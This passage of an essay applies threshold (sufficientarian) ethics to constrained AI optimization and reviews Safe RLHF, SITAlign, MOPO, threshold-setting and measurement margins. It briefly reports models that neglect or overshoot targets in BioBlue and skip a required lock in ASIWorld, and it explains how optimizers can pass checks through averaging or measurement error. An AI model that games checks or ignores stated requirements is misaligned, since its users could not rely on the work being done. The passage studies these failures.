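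This case is extreme because the objective is a straight line and the optimizer jumps from one end to the other, but real systems have milder versions of the problem. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, writes that penalty and Lagrangian methods often satisfy constraints weakly or oscillate. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that the guarantees for adjusted weights hold only on average, and that averaging a large model's parameters does not produce a model with the average behavior. It uses a fixed penalty instead. Many language-model methods also penalize the model for moving away from its starting version, so the model responds gradually to a change in the weight and the weight settles more easily.

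When the thresholds conflict, some shortfall always remains, so the adjusted weights keep rising throughout training. Pleasure soon gets none of the 100 units, and how the other three goods share them depends on how fast each weight has grown, which is a strange way to divide them.

The remaining option is a strict order of goals, in which a lower goal only decides between plans that tie on every higher one. A designer might rank reaching the health threshold first, then relationships, then autonomy, then pleasure. With thresholds of 40, this yields (0, 40, 40, 20). A strict order always produces an answer, and the designer can see beforehand which good will fall short. But it needs thresholds to work. If the top goal were "as much health as possible", the optimizer would pick (0, 100, 0, 0), and the lower goals would have no effect because no other plan ties with that one.

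An optimizer that follows a strict order will give up any amount of a lower goal to advance a higher one. Suppose the last point of health, from 39 to 40, takes 30 units to provide because it requires a very expensive treatment. The optimizer provides it and ends up with 40 for health, 31 for relationships and nothing for autonomy, a total shortfall of 49. An optimizer with an equal penalty of 2 for each good would stop at 39 for health and have enough left for 40 for relationships and 21 for autonomy, a total shortfall of 20. Most people would probably prefer the second result, and cases like this lead Knight and Shields to reject absolute priority.

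### Why an average is not enough

The discussion so far has assumed only one person. With many people, the designers can require either that everyone reach the threshold for health or that the average level of health reach it. The two conditions look similar in code, but the average is much easier to work with.

If a threshold applies to the average rather than to each person, an optimizer will leave behind the people who are hardest to help. Suppose two people have 30 points of health each and the threshold is 50. One lives in a city, where raising health by a point takes one unit of resources, and the other lives in a remote village, where it takes four. Bringing both to 50 takes 100 units. Bringing the average to 50 takes only 40 if all 40 points go to the person in the city, who ends up at 70 while the villager stays at 30. The optimizer can then use the remaining 60 units to pursue its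 objective.

The same problem arises in training language models to give safe responses. Safe RLHF, a common approach which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, scores each response for helpfulness and harm, and maximizes helpfulness while keeping the average harm score at or below a limit. A very low harm score on one response can therefore offset an unsafe score on another. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model answers two prompts with harm scores of −10 and 5, where any score above 0 is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model passes despite the unsafe answer.

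Peng and colleagues' remedy is to give every response its own limit. The training process sorts each batch of responses into safe and unsafe. On the safe ones, it trains the model only to be more helpful. On the unsafe ones, it also trains the model to reduce harm, with a weight that can rise during training but never fall, up to a cap. As that weight grows, helpfulness makes up a smaller share of the training objective for an unsafe response, one half when the weight is 1 and one tenth when it is 9. The method thus comes close to strictly ranking harm reduction above helpfulness. Peng and colleagues gave up the ordinary adjusted weights partly because the theory behind them requires that some version of the model meet every condition with room to spare, which is unlikely when every response has its own condition.

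They tested the method on Alpaca-7B, a small language model that gave safe responses to 44% of the test prompts before the training. Safe RLHF brought the average harm score down to −12.5, far below the limit of 0, but 9.4% of the responses were still unsafe. The new method, which sets a limit on every response, gave an only slightly lower average of −13.9, but just 3.9% of the responses were unsafe. So two models with nearly the same average harm score can differ more than twofold in how often they give unsafe responses. On another small model, Llama 3.2-3B, the unsafe share was 23.3% under Safe RLHF and 8.5% under the new method, although the averages also differed a lot (−6.9 and −12.4). Safe RLHF made the models less helpful than they were before the training, but the new method didn't.

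These shares come from the same kind of scoring model that the training used. GPT-4 rated 72% of the Alpaca model's responses safe under the new method and 51% under Safe RLHF. The ranking is the same, but more than a quarter of the new method's responses fail a condition that was supposed to apply to all of them. A limit on every response is a better target than a limit on the average, but the trained model may still not meet it.

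*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues against conditions on single responses because enforcing them would mean training against the worst case and would make the optimization "brittle". The same concern applies to conditions on individual people. If each of the 5,000 conditions for a thousand people has a 0.1% chance of a false reading of "too low", a plan that meets them all has less than a 1% chance of passing, so a literal hard constraint would block almost every plan.

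Peng and colleagues avoid much of this by adding up the violations instead of reacting to the worst one, so a single false reading adds only its own small amount. Their method differs from *Certifiable Safe RLHF* mainly in the order of two steps. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* averages the scores and then ignores the result if it is below the limit, so scores of −10 and 5 incur no penalty. Peng and colleagues count only the part of each score above the limit and then average, which gives a penalty of 2.5. Alkire and Foster's adjusted poverty gap works the same way. Peng and colleagues' order seems clearly right for an AI system with welfare thresholds, since one person's excellent health does not improve anyone else's.

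Averages over time and over chance can hide shortfalls in the same way. Agnihotri's general version of the problem limits the long-run average of each cost. Such a rule would allow a person to have perfect health for forty years and none for the next forty. Safe RLHF limits expected harm, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that the method gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to stay within even that limit.

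### Thresholds in language models

Two recent methods apply the whole formula, maximizing one criterion and setting thresholds for the others. Their criteria are qualities of text, such as helpfulness, humour and faithfulness to a source, rather than welfare goods. The results are therefore evidence about whether the mathematics works inside a neural network, but they don't show that anyone's life would go better.

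*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, a method based on the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people often "satisfice", pursuing their main goal while making sure that other things are good enough. To see whether harmlessness has a natural threshold, the researchers generated responses to a set of risky prompts, scored them for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0, and asked GPT-4 which ones were harmless. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses scoring above −12 to be harmless. The researchers concluded that pushing the score much higher would gain little, and used −12 as the threshold.

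SITAlign works while the model generates text and leaves the model unchanged. At each step it takes ten candidates for the next word or word fragment, estimates how the finished response would score on each criterion with each candidate, and calculates the Lagrange multipliers with a quick approximation. It then shifts the probabilities towards candidates that do well on the main criterion and on any criterion in danger of falling below its threshold. A user could therefore change a threshold from one conversation to the next without retraining the model.

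The researchers compared SITAlign with MOD, a method that maximizes a weighted mix of the criteria. GPT-4 judged how often each method's response was at least as good as a baseline model's. SITAlign did 22.3% better than MOD on helpfulness while meeting its harmlessness threshold, and about 10% better when the threshold was for humour. MOD scored higher on the criteria that had thresholds, as one would expect, since it kept improving them past the point where SITAlign stopped. When the researchers raised the harmlessness threshold, helpfulness fell, and harmlessness rose slightly and then levelled off. The 100-unit example has the same pattern, in which a higher threshold always lowers the score on the objective and brings smaller and smaller benefits.

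These experiments provide limited evidence about the AI proposal because each had only one threshold. SITAlign also applies its threshold to an expected score, so the problem with averages remains. A response that clears −12 still had up to a one in ten chance of being rated harmful by GPT-4. That risk may be acceptable for a chatbot's tone, but it would be a poor standard for keeping people alive.

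*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents MOPO, a method that retrains a model using pairs of responses that people have compared on several criteria. MOPO maximizes how often people would prefer the model's responses on the main criterion, while requiring a minimum rate of preference on each of the others. It raises the weight of any criterion on which the model does badly.

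A mistake in measuring a criterion with a threshold can make a failing model appear to pass, so MOPO applies the threshold to a deliberately pessimistic estimate. If the estimated preference rate was 0.62 and the pessimistic estimate was 0.57, the model would miss a threshold of 0.60. Mistakes in measuring the main criterion do little harm as long as the better responses still score higher. The same precaution would make sense for thresholds on health or friendship, which are harder to measure than how much people like a paragraph.

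The team tested MOPO with three criteria on Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model. The table compares MOPO with PARM, a rival method that needs the user to supply weights, and with models trained on one criterion alone. Higher scores are better.

| | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness alone | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| Trained on humour alone | −0.81 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
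| Trained on harmlessness alone | −0.79 | −0.92 | 0.42 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The models trained on one criterion do very well on it and badly on the other two, much like the optimizer that puts all 100 units into pleasure. MOPO's helpfulness score is about half the best one, but its scores on all three criteria are positive. Its lead over PARM is less impressive. It trails PARM on harmlessness here, and in a two-criterion test on the even smaller model phi-1.5, it scored 0.29 and 0.26 against PARM's 0.28 and 0.24, which is within the variation between runs.

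MOPO lets its thresholds fall when performance falls, which would be dangerous in a system with welfare thresholds because a sufficientarian minimum has to stay in place when performance drops. The team didn't know in advance what levels the model could reach, so the program regularly resets each threshold to a fixed fraction of what the model has recently achieved. In the experiments the models improved steadily, and their thresholds could rise with them. But the same formula can lower the thresholds. With a fraction of 0.9, a model at 0.60 gets a threshold of 0.54. If it slips to 0.54, the next threshold is 0.49, and the one after that could be 0.44.

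### Can language models hold several targets at once?

SITAlign and MOPO build the thresholds into the optimization procedure. Another approach is to tell a language model the thresholds and rely on it to meet them. This depends on the model keeping to several thresholds throughout a long task, and early evidence on whether models can do so was discouraging.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in very simple simulations. In one, the model had to keep a single quantity close to a target of 100. The quantity drifted at random by a few units per step, and the model could add to it or wait. The model earned a point for each unit it added, but once the quantity was more than 10 units from the target, it lost ten points for every unit of distance. Each model had ten runs of 100 steps, and both mostly succeeded.

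Then the researchers added another quantity with the same rules. The two were independent, so the task was the earlier one done twice. Both models often let one quantity rise far above its target, usually after a period of sensible behaviour. In one run, GPT-4o mini began increasing the amount it added to the second quantity by five at almost every step, until it was adding over 300 at a time. The quantity ended almost 11,000 above its target. In the second-to-last step, the model earned 325 points for what it added and lost about 110,000 for being over the target, although it had access to both figures throughout the run.

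Overshooting a target doesn't necessarily mean missing a threshold. In that run the other quantity stayed within a few points of its target, so both quantities would have met minimums set a little below their targets. But that example had no budget. When resources are limited, every unit of overshoot comes from something else. In another of the simulations, the models had 10 units per step to divide between two goals, with diminishing returns to each and a penalty for imbalance. From the eleventh step of one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all 10 units to the first goal every time, and finished with 1,076 for one goal and 154 for the other. A reminder in the instructions to keep the two in balance helped, but didn't always prevent this.

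Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations and don't claim to know which is right. The models may be copying their own recent actions. They may also have learned from training that more is better, or that scores on different goals add up, in which case putting everything into one goal can look as good as any balance between them. The evidence is limited because the researchers looked for failures by hand and reported examples instead of failure rates, and because both models date from 2024 and were small even then.

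Tests from 2026 use newer models but different tasks, so they don't settle whether a current model would keep to two targets for 100 steps. *Push Your Agent* (2026) asked AI agents to find a set number of valid items. Many could find 10, but their performance collapsed by 50 or 100. Adding a control program raised the success rate of agents running on GPT-5.4 by 61 percentage points, which suggests that ordinary software around a model can help considerably to keep it to a numerical target. However, these agents had only one target, so there was no other good for them to neglect.

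*ASIWorld* (October 2026) placed current models in a simulated world where they had to survive and build. The instructions for one project required a lock on the door, but the project's counter, which ran to 37, didn't include it. After reaching 37, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder installed the lock, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra moved on to something else without installing it.

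## How are thresholds chosen, and how is reaching them measured?

Every system described so far started from thresholds that somebody had already chosen. The invented examples set the threshold for health at 50 and for knowledge at 40, but the arithmetic would have worked just as well with 30 and 70. The designer of a real system has to say why a person with 50 points of health has enough and a person with 45 doesn't, and then has to measure how much health people have. Philosophers have written a great deal about why to have a threshold, but much less about how to pick the number. Basili and colleagues complain that the literature is "almost silent" on this, although no sufficientarian rule can work without one.

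### What makes a level enough

Whether someone has enough depends on what the threshold is supposed to mark. Irena, for example, cleans offices at night. She eats properly, rents a dry room and is in fair health, but she sleeps through the day, has no close friends and hasn't had a free evening in two years. When people ask, she says she is content.

If the threshold is set at basic needs, a person has enough when those needs are met. Everyone needs food, water, shelter and some safety, whatever else they want, so this threshold is easy to defend. It is also fairly easy to measure whether someone has reached it, for example by counting calories for food.

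Nussbaum sets the line higher, at a life worthy of human dignity. *Capabilitarian Sufficiency* illustrates the difference with food. Eating just enough to survive might be enough for an animal, but it falls short of eating in a human way. By this standard, Irena probably has too little friendship and play. The standard isn't numerical, though. Nussbaum advises taking the capabilities one at a time and asking what respect for people's equal dignity requires, and two careful people could reach different answers.

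Axelsen and Nielsen base the threshold on freedom from duress. In criminal law, people who offend under a serious threat are less culpable because almost anyone might have given in, and *Freedom from Duress* applies this idea to whole lives. People are under duress when they face pressure that would impede "any normal human being's ability to succeed" in their situation, and they have enough when they are free of such pressure in every central area of life. Irena's hours seem to be pressure of this kind, since most people who worked them would struggle to keep friends. Axelsen and Nielsen also express the standard as a probability, saying that people should have a sufficient chance of succeeding as, for example, parents or informed citizens. This ground is probably the most useful to a designer because researchers can study how people in a given situation usually fare, though someone still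 has to decide whether a sufficient chance is 60% or 90%.

Frankfurt and Huseby use contentment to set the threshold. Timmer points out that Frankfurt's formula contains two standards, actual contentment and reasonable contentment. Irena meets the first if she is telling the truth. The second requires a judgement about what she could fairly ask of other people, and many would say she fails it because she could fairly ask for an evening off.

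Roger Crisp (2003) sets the threshold at the level of welfare above which an impartial spectator, a figure he takes from Adam Smith, would no longer feel compassion for a person. This naturally explains why a rich man who wants to be richer has no urgent claim on anyone. But the spectator is imaginary, so in practice a designer who used this test would be consulting their own compassion.

### Casal's dilemma

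These grounds put the threshold at very different heights, and Casal argued in 2007 that sufficientarians face a problem whether it is low or high. With a low threshold, such as basic needs, getting people over it is clearly urgent, but it is much less obvious why inequality above it, such as that between Irena and a billionaire, shouldn't matter. Indifference to inequality is easier to accept above a high threshold, such as contentment, because contented people have little to complain about, but getting people over that threshold is no longer urgent. A mildly dissatisfied dentist would fall below it, and it is hard to believe that justice critically requires making her content.

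One response is to use more than one threshold. In a 2020 version of his theory, Huseby attaches the urgency to a low threshold and the indifference to a high one, so that a single threshold doesn't have to mark both. Nielsen (2025), in *Multiple Threshold Sufficientarianism*, also thinks the best sufficientarian theory of justice has several thresholds. He builds his version by combining parts of existing theories, including Shields's idea that reasons shift at a threshold.

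The AI proposal often faces the same dilemma in practice, even though it doesn't claim that inequality above the thresholds is unimportant. An optimizer has no reason to raise anyone above a binding threshold, so if the thresholds are low, the system will often act as if that inequality didn't matter, whatever its designers believe. If they are high, it will sacrifice any amount of its objective to give the dentist the last bit of contentment needed to reach the threshold.

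How high the thresholds should be therefore depends on how much of what people care about the objective already includes. If the objective is as narrow as pleasure, they should be high, because nothing else in the system will supply the other goods. Thresholds close to basic needs might be enough if the objective already covers most of those goods.

### Asking people to agree on a minimum

A designer who can't derive a threshold from dignity or duress could ask the people it will affect. Researchers in the UK have done this for household budgets since 2008. Their Minimum Income Standard is the income a household needs to reach a standard of living that members of the public agree is acceptable.

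The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2026* (2026) bases its minimum on a list of necessities that groups of people draw up from scratch every four years. New groups review the list two years later, and in the years between, the researchers only adjust the prices. The latest review involved 13 groups of seven to nine people, who met in cities such as Nottingham, Cardiff and Edinburgh between October 2025 and February 2026. Pensioners and parents each discussed the needs of their own group. A group could change an item only if it gave a clear reason and reached consensus.

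Experts have a limited role. A nutritionist turns the groups' meal ideas into a weekly menu and suggests healthier options, which later groups check. The lists are very specific and include supermarket own-brand food but not the cheapest range, some money for eating out, and a washing machine, because landlords at the lower end of the market don't always provide one.

The researchers then work out what everything costs. In 2026 a single working-age adult has to earn £31,500 a year to reach the standard, and a couple with two children £77,400 between them. The previous edition, *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2025* (2025), gave figures of £30,500 and £74,000. Many people are well below the standard. After housing costs, a lone parent with two children who works full time on the legal minimum wage reaches 67% of it, and a working-age household without children that lives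 on benefits reaches 24%.

The method produces an exact figure without first settling the theory of welfare, and later groups can correct the figure. Its use for the AI proposal is limited because income is only a means to welfare goods. Someone who can afford the bus fare to visit friends may not have any. Groups would have to discuss friendship, knowledge and autonomy directly, and it isn't clear that they would reach consensus as easily as they do about washing machines.

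The latest review also changed a minimum for reasons that had little to do with what people need. Earlier groups had agreed that pensioners and families with children could live in social housing, which councils and housing associations let at low rents. The 2026 groups still thought this housing was good enough, but no longer believed that households could get it within a reasonable time. In Mansfield, the expected wait for a home with three or more bedrooms is 75.5 years. The budgets now assume private renting, which adds about £5,000 a year to what a single pensioner needs and about £7,800 to what a lone parent with two children has to earn. Participants complained about mould, slow repairs and landlords who can ask tenants to leave.

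A shortage raised the threshold in this case because the threshold was a sum of money. If the groups had set a threshold for secure housing itself, the same reasoning could have lowered it, since people who think a secure home is unrealistic may stop listing it as a minimum. That lower threshold would be a bad instruction for a system that might be able to build the houses. Designers who use public deliberation should probably ask people separately what would be enough and what they think is achievable.

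### Putting the thresholds to a vote

Deliberation by a hundred or so people leaves out almost everyone. Timmer suggests setting thresholds through fair democratic procedures. On this view, the threshold is T and not T − 1 because people chose T fairly, and that settles the matter for now, provided that they can challenge it later. Nicole Hassoun (2021) sets the threshold at what a reasonable, free and caring person would judge that someone needs for a minimally good life. This judge is close to Crisp's spectator, except that real people could try to meet the description, and voters could use it as a guide.

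People may also vote insincerely. If five voters think the threshold for health should be 30, 40, 50, 60 and 90, the average is 54, and the voter who favours 60 can raise it to exactly 60 by voting 90. The median is 50, which she can't change by voting 90. She could move it only by voting below 50, which would take it further from what she wants. The median is also the lowest threshold that a majority accepts as enough, because three of the five accept 50 and only two accept 49.

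Basili and colleagues prove that this works for many goods at once, even when voters propose lists of minimum bundles instead of one threshold per good. Under majority rule, a bundle counts as enough if more than half of the proposals count it as enough. Nobody can then get a result they prefer by misstating their view, and if everyone makes the same proposal, it wins. The proof belongs to a model with four assumptions:

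- Each good comes in a finite number of levels, such as whole points from 0 to 100.
- It is possible to observe and verify how much of each good a person has.
- Voters have single-peaked preferences. Each has one favourite proposal, and never prefers a proposal further away to one that lies between it and the favourite.
- The number of voters is odd. (In an even group, a chair could have two votes.)

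The assumptions of a finite scale and an odd number of voters are harmless. Verifying how much friendship people have is hard, although this affects the use of the thresholds more than the vote on them. Single-peaked preferences seem reasonable for most goods but can fail. A voter might think that schooling is worth requiring only if it goes far enough to lead to a job, so that 80 is best, 0 is second best, and 40 is worst because it takes time without leading to a job. If the other two voters choose 0 and 40, her honest vote for 80 produces 40, so she does better by voting dishonestly for 0, which produces 0.

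Majority rule can also produce a result that no voter proposed. Suppose three voters want thresholds for health and friendship of (60, 20), (20, 60) and (40, 40). Only the third accepts (40, 40), but two accept (60, 40) and two accept (40, 60). Majority rule therefore sets two alternative minimum bundles, although each voter asked for a single threshold per good. The designer could avoid this by holding a separate vote on each good, but the median thresholds would then be 40 and 40, which two of the three voters consider too little.

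Even if a vote rewards honesty, a healthy majority might set the threshold for medical care too low, and children and future people have no vote. Nussbaum wants her thresholds in constitutions, which ordinary majorities usually can't change. A designer might similarly let people vote to raise thresholds but not to lower them below some fixed level.

### Looking for the point where more stops helping

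Researchers can sometimes look for a threshold in data. In 2023 Moskovitz and colleagues studied language models trained on composite reward models, which score a text by combining several measures of quality. Training a model to score higher on a measure improved its texts up to a point, after which they got worse, because the measure was only a stand-in for quality. Where this point lay depended partly on how the measures were correlated. They then used these points as thresholds in constrained training, with weights that were adjusted automatically. However, their thresholds were ceilings that stopped the model from pushing a measure too far, whereas a sufficiency threshold ensures that people have at least a certain amount of a good.

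Later methods used minimums. SITAlign used data to set its harmlessness threshold at the point where a higher score seemed to bring little benefit. MOPO's moving thresholds are convenient for training but are unrelated to how much is enough.

The approach could work for goods that a person can have completely. Timmer gives the example of freedom from deprivation: once people are free from deprivation, calling them extremely free from it makes no relevant difference. If health were like this, a study could find the level above which further improvement no longer helped people. But the study would need a separate measure of how well people's lives go, and designers use thresholds because they don't trust any single measure of that. Many goods also seem to keep helping, but by less and less. In the earlier example with 100 units, each extra point of health was worth a little less than the one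 before, so the data would not have shown that 20 was the place to stop.

### Are thresholds arbitrary?

Critics conclude that no particular level can be justified. Arneson rejects a threshold for meaningful agency because agency comes in degrees, and he sees no point on the scale at which the demands of justice begin. Arneson can ask of any level a sufficientarian names why it shouldn't be slightly higher or lower.

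Timmer replies that this is like arguing that day and night are the same because nobody can name the moment when one becomes the other. Some people clearly have enough and others clearly don't, even if there is a grey area in between. This answers the philosophical objection well, but it is less reassuring about an optimizer, which needs an exact number. When that threshold binds, the optimizer will put everyone at it, so a number in the grey area would leave the whole population there.

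Timmer also distinguishes natural thresholds from political ones. A natural threshold is a fact that someone could discover, such as the amount of money at which a person is content. A political threshold is part of a reasonable agreement about what people owe one another. It may be arbitrary in the way a voting age of 18 is. A country needs some voting age, and a fair procedure can choose 18 even though 17 or 19 would also have worked. Timmer thinks sufficientarians should defend political thresholds. The AI proposal can use them too, since its thresholds only have to work as a safeguard.

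A range of thresholds can also replace the single number. Suppose any level of health from 40 to 60 could reasonably count as enough. One outcome is then better than another only if it leaves fewer people below each threshold in that range. If Ann has 38 and Ben has 95, an outcome with 42 for each is better at a threshold of 40, because nobody is below it, but worse at 50, because both are. So neither outcome is better overall. An outcome with 61 for each is better at every threshold in the range. A wider range is easier to defend but leaves more comparisons undecided, and someone still has to choose where it begins and ends.

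Under a constraint, the system has to either allow a plan or rule it out. Timmer suggests that when it is unclear whether people have enough, we should act as if they don't. If the designers follow this advice, the system will use a single threshold at the top of the interval, in this case 60. This seems right for a binding threshold, although a higher threshold takes more resources to meet.

### What people have and what they could have

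A person's level of a welfare good cannot be measured directly, so researchers use an indicator, a measured quantity that stands in for the good. Alkire and Foster, for example, used body mass in their Indonesian survey. Most indicators measure what people have or do, but Nussbaum, Axelsen and Nielsen want thresholds for what people are able to have.

How one person's life turns out is poor evidence of the opportunities they had. If the threshold for friendship is an 80% chance of making close friends for anyone who wants them, one in five people exactly at the threshold will end up with none, so Irena's lack of friends shows little by itself. But if a survey found that only 40 out of 100 night cleaners who wanted close friends had any, their chances would almost certainly be below 80%. Opportunities are therefore best measured in groups, whereas the AI is meant to secure the threshold for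 each individual. If Irena is unusually shy or partly deaf, her chances may be much worse than the average for her job.

Indicators of achievement can also make people look better off than they are. A woman whose husband lets her see her friends on Sundays may score well on friendship, although he could stop her tomorrow. Asking people why they have or lack something can catch some of these cases. The hermit and the old man whose friends have died, for example, would give very different answers.

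### People who have got used to having little

Asking people can also mislead, because those who have gone without something for a long time may stop wanting it. Philosophers call such altered wants adaptive preferences, and Axelsen and Nielsen mention them as a reason not to rely on what people prefer. Irena may be content because she likes quiet days, or because she gave up on having free evenings years ago, and she would give the same answer on a questionnaire in either case.

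Adaptation to poor conditions does more damage if contentment is the threshold than if it is only an indicator. If the threshold is 50 points of health, a medical examination can correct a sick man's report that he feels fine, but if the threshold is contentment, his report is true by definition. People who have learned to expect less would then count as having enough with less. Designers can therefore use self-reports as evidence of whether people reach a threshold, but using them to set the threshold would be risky.

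Outside observers also misjudge how well people's lives are going. Davies (2023), in *What Do ‘Humans’ Need?*, argues that thresholds based on universal human goods tend to be either too low or a poor fit for people with significant cognitive disabilities, and notes that some sufficientarians use people's own evaluations of their lives instead. Someone who becomes deaf and learns sign language may say that life is as good as before, and may be right, even if a health index rates it lower.

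A sensible compromise is to give low self-reports more weight than high ones. People rarely adapt by becoming more miserable than their situation warrants, so a low self-report is good evidence that something is missing, even if every other indicator looks fine. A high self-report is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because people can adapt to deprivation. It needs support from a measure that adaptation doesn't affect, such as a blood test or a count of hours worked.

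### Benchmarks for human flourishing

AI researchers have begun to score language models on dimensions that resemble a list of welfare goods. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) presents the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which covers character, close relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Other language models, each playing a specialist in one dimension, grade a model's answers against a list of criteria. The researchers set a threshold of 90 out of 100, and no model reached it on all seven dimensions.

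They chose 90 as a demanding but achievable target that would encourage improvement, and ruled out 100 as unrealistic. This reasoning uses none of the grounds that philosophers offer for a threshold. The number works more like the mark for a top grade, and the same number applies to both faith and finances.

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) reports that the 28 models in the original evaluation scored from the high 40s to the high 80s. They did better on finances and health than on faith, relationships and purpose. This follow-up attributes the gap to the models' difficulty with questions that depend on values, and measures flourishing from an explicitly Christian perspective instead. The choice of perspective can change the scores, since advice to a grieving person that never mentions God might score well by one account of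 flourishing and badly by another.

Both benchmarks grade what models write, so they don't measure whether anyone is flourishing. A chatbot could give excellent advice about friendship to people who still remain alone. The benchmarks are more useful as an early attempt to write down criteria for goods such as meaning. Anyone who wants to set thresholds for these goods will need such criteria.

### Errors and safety margins

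Even a good indicator is sometimes wrong, and the errors matter more with an optimizer because it leaves people exactly at the threshold. Suppose Irena's measured health is exactly at the threshold of 50, and the measurement is as likely to be too high as too low. With no other information, there is a 50% chance that her true health is below the threshold. If her measured friendship and knowledge are also exactly at their thresholds, and the errors are independent, the chance that she truly reaches all three is one in eight.

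The remedy is to add a safety margin by aiming for a measured level somewhat above the threshold. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a margin of 1.645 standard deviations gives a 95% chance of actually reaching one threshold. With a threshold of 50 and a standard deviation of 5 points, the system would aim for about 58. With the same margin for each of three goods, the chance of reaching all three thresholds rises to 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%.

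| Number of goods | Chance of truly reaching all, no margin | Chance with a margin of 1.645 | Margin needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 1.645 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 86% | 2.12 |
| 5 | 3% | 77% | 2.32 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 60% | 2.57 |

Measurement errors are often correlated. A cheerful person may overstate their health, their friendships and their freedom in the same survey. If the errors always rose and fell together, the chance of scoring above every threshold would be the same as the chance of scoring above one, but people who scored below one threshold would tend to score below all of them.

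Knowing how health varies across the population can help in interpreting a measurement. If true health averages 70, with a standard deviation of 10, then someone who measures 50 is probably healthier than that, and the chance that they are truly below 50 is only about 19%. This estimate no longer holds once an optimizer has pushed everyone down to 50 to save resources.

Searching through many plans makes it more likely that one will pass through measurement error, even if nobody tampers with the measurements. Suppose 20 cheap plans would each leave Irena's health at 45. Each has a 16% chance of a lucky estimate of 50 or more, so there is a 97% chance that at least one seems to pass, and the optimizer will choose it because it is cheap. With the margin of 8 points, the chance falls to 8%, but if the system can generate a thousand such plans, it rises to 98%. A margin that is safe when the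 optimizer compares a few plans may therefore be useless when it compares many. It helps to measure the chosen plan again with fresh data, because a plan that passed by luck is unlikely to pass again.

Margins also help little when errors all go in the same direction. If people who have adapted to poor health overstate their health by 15 points on average, someone who reports 58 has only about a 9% chance of truly having reached 50. The designers would have to find the bias and subtract it, or use a different indicator.

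The margins take resources from everything else. In the 100-unit example with thresholds of 20, an error of 2 points and a margin of 1.645 standard deviations would raise the three targets to about 23 and reduce pleasure from 40 to 30. True welfare would rise slightly, because the best division was 25 of each good. Meeting every threshold requires a larger margin as the number of people grows. For a thousand people with five goods each, the same margin would still leave about 250 of the 5,000 thresholds unmet. A 95% chance of meeting all of them would require a margin of about 4.3 standard deviations. With an error of 5 points, the system would have to aim for 71 points of health to be reasonably sure of giving everyone 50.

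## What if some thresholds cannot be met or guaranteed?

Aiming for 71 points of health so that everyone actually has 50 takes resources, and there may not be enough. In the earlier example, an optimizer with 100 units can't meet thresholds of 40 each for health, relationships and autonomy, so a hard constraint rules out every plan. The designers also need a rule for ranking plans that fall short, even outside emergencies. A system deployed in the conditions the earlier study found in India, where 97% of people lacked at least one of ten goods, would need this rule immediately.

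### Choosing among plans that fail

The designers could count the thresholds a plan meets, add up its shortfalls, or square each shortfall before adding. Squaring makes one large shortfall count for more than several small ones with the same total.

| Health, relationships, autonomy | Thresholds met | Total shortfall | Sum of squared shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 20 | 2 | 20 | 400 |
| 40, 30, 30 | 1 | 20 | 200 |
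| 33⅓ each | 0 | 20 | 133 |

Counting favours the first plan and squaring favours the equal split, while the total shortfall is the same for all three.

These rules correspond to a family of poverty measures that the economists James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke published in 1984. Their formula takes each poor person's shortfall as a share of the poverty line, raises it to a power, and averages the results over the whole population, counting everyone who isn't poor as zero. Alkire and Foster's three measures extend the formula to several goods, using powers of 0, 1 and 2. Higher powers put more weight on the largest shortfall. Basili and colleagues examine the extreme case, a rule that compares the largest shortfalls first and uses the next largest only to break ties.

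The rules differ more when some goods take more units per point than others. Suppose a point of autonomy takes two units instead of one, so that meeting all three thresholds would take 160 units. The optimizer follows its ranking rule first, then uses any leftover units to increase pleasure, its objective.

| Ranking rule | Health, relationships, autonomy | Left for pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Most thresholds met | 40, 40, 0 | 20 |
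| Smallest total shortfall | 40, 40, 10 | 0 |
| Smallest sum of squares | 30, 30, 20 | 0 |
| Largest shortfall first | 25, 25, 25 | 0 |

Under the counting rule, the optimizer spends the last 20 units on pleasure, because spending them on autonomy wouldn't bring it to 40 and so wouldn't raise the count. Minimizing the total shortfall avoids this, but the good that takes the most resources to raise still goes last. The largest-first rule protects autonomy by spending half the budget on it, which leaves the other two goods far below their thresholds. Squaring the shortfalls is a compromise, and it seems the best default when part of a good is worth having.

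Sometimes having only part of what you need of a good is worth almost nothing. Suppose three people in a lifeboat each need 40 units of water to survive the voyage, and they have 100. If they share it equally, all three will die, but maximizing the number who get enough would save two. Hun Chung has argued that sufficientarian views give the wrong answers in lifeboat cases, and he proposed prospect utilitarianism partly for that reason. Cato and Chung compare the two approaches in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*. A designer could maximize the number of people who get enough for survival thresholds, and minimize squared shortfalls for goods such as education, where half of enough is still useful.

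Outside lifeboat cases, it is dangerous to maximize the number of people who have enough, as Frankfurt proposed. Suppose that the threshold is 40 points, Gus has 39, Hana has 10, and there is nothing more to hand out. The rule favours taking a point from Hana and giving it to Gus, because that raises the number of people who have enough. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, object that the rule can recommend very unequal distributions when resources run short. It also fails the Pareto principle, on which a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Raising Hana from 10 to 30 without making anyone worse off would leave the number unchanged, so the rule would not treat it as an improvement.

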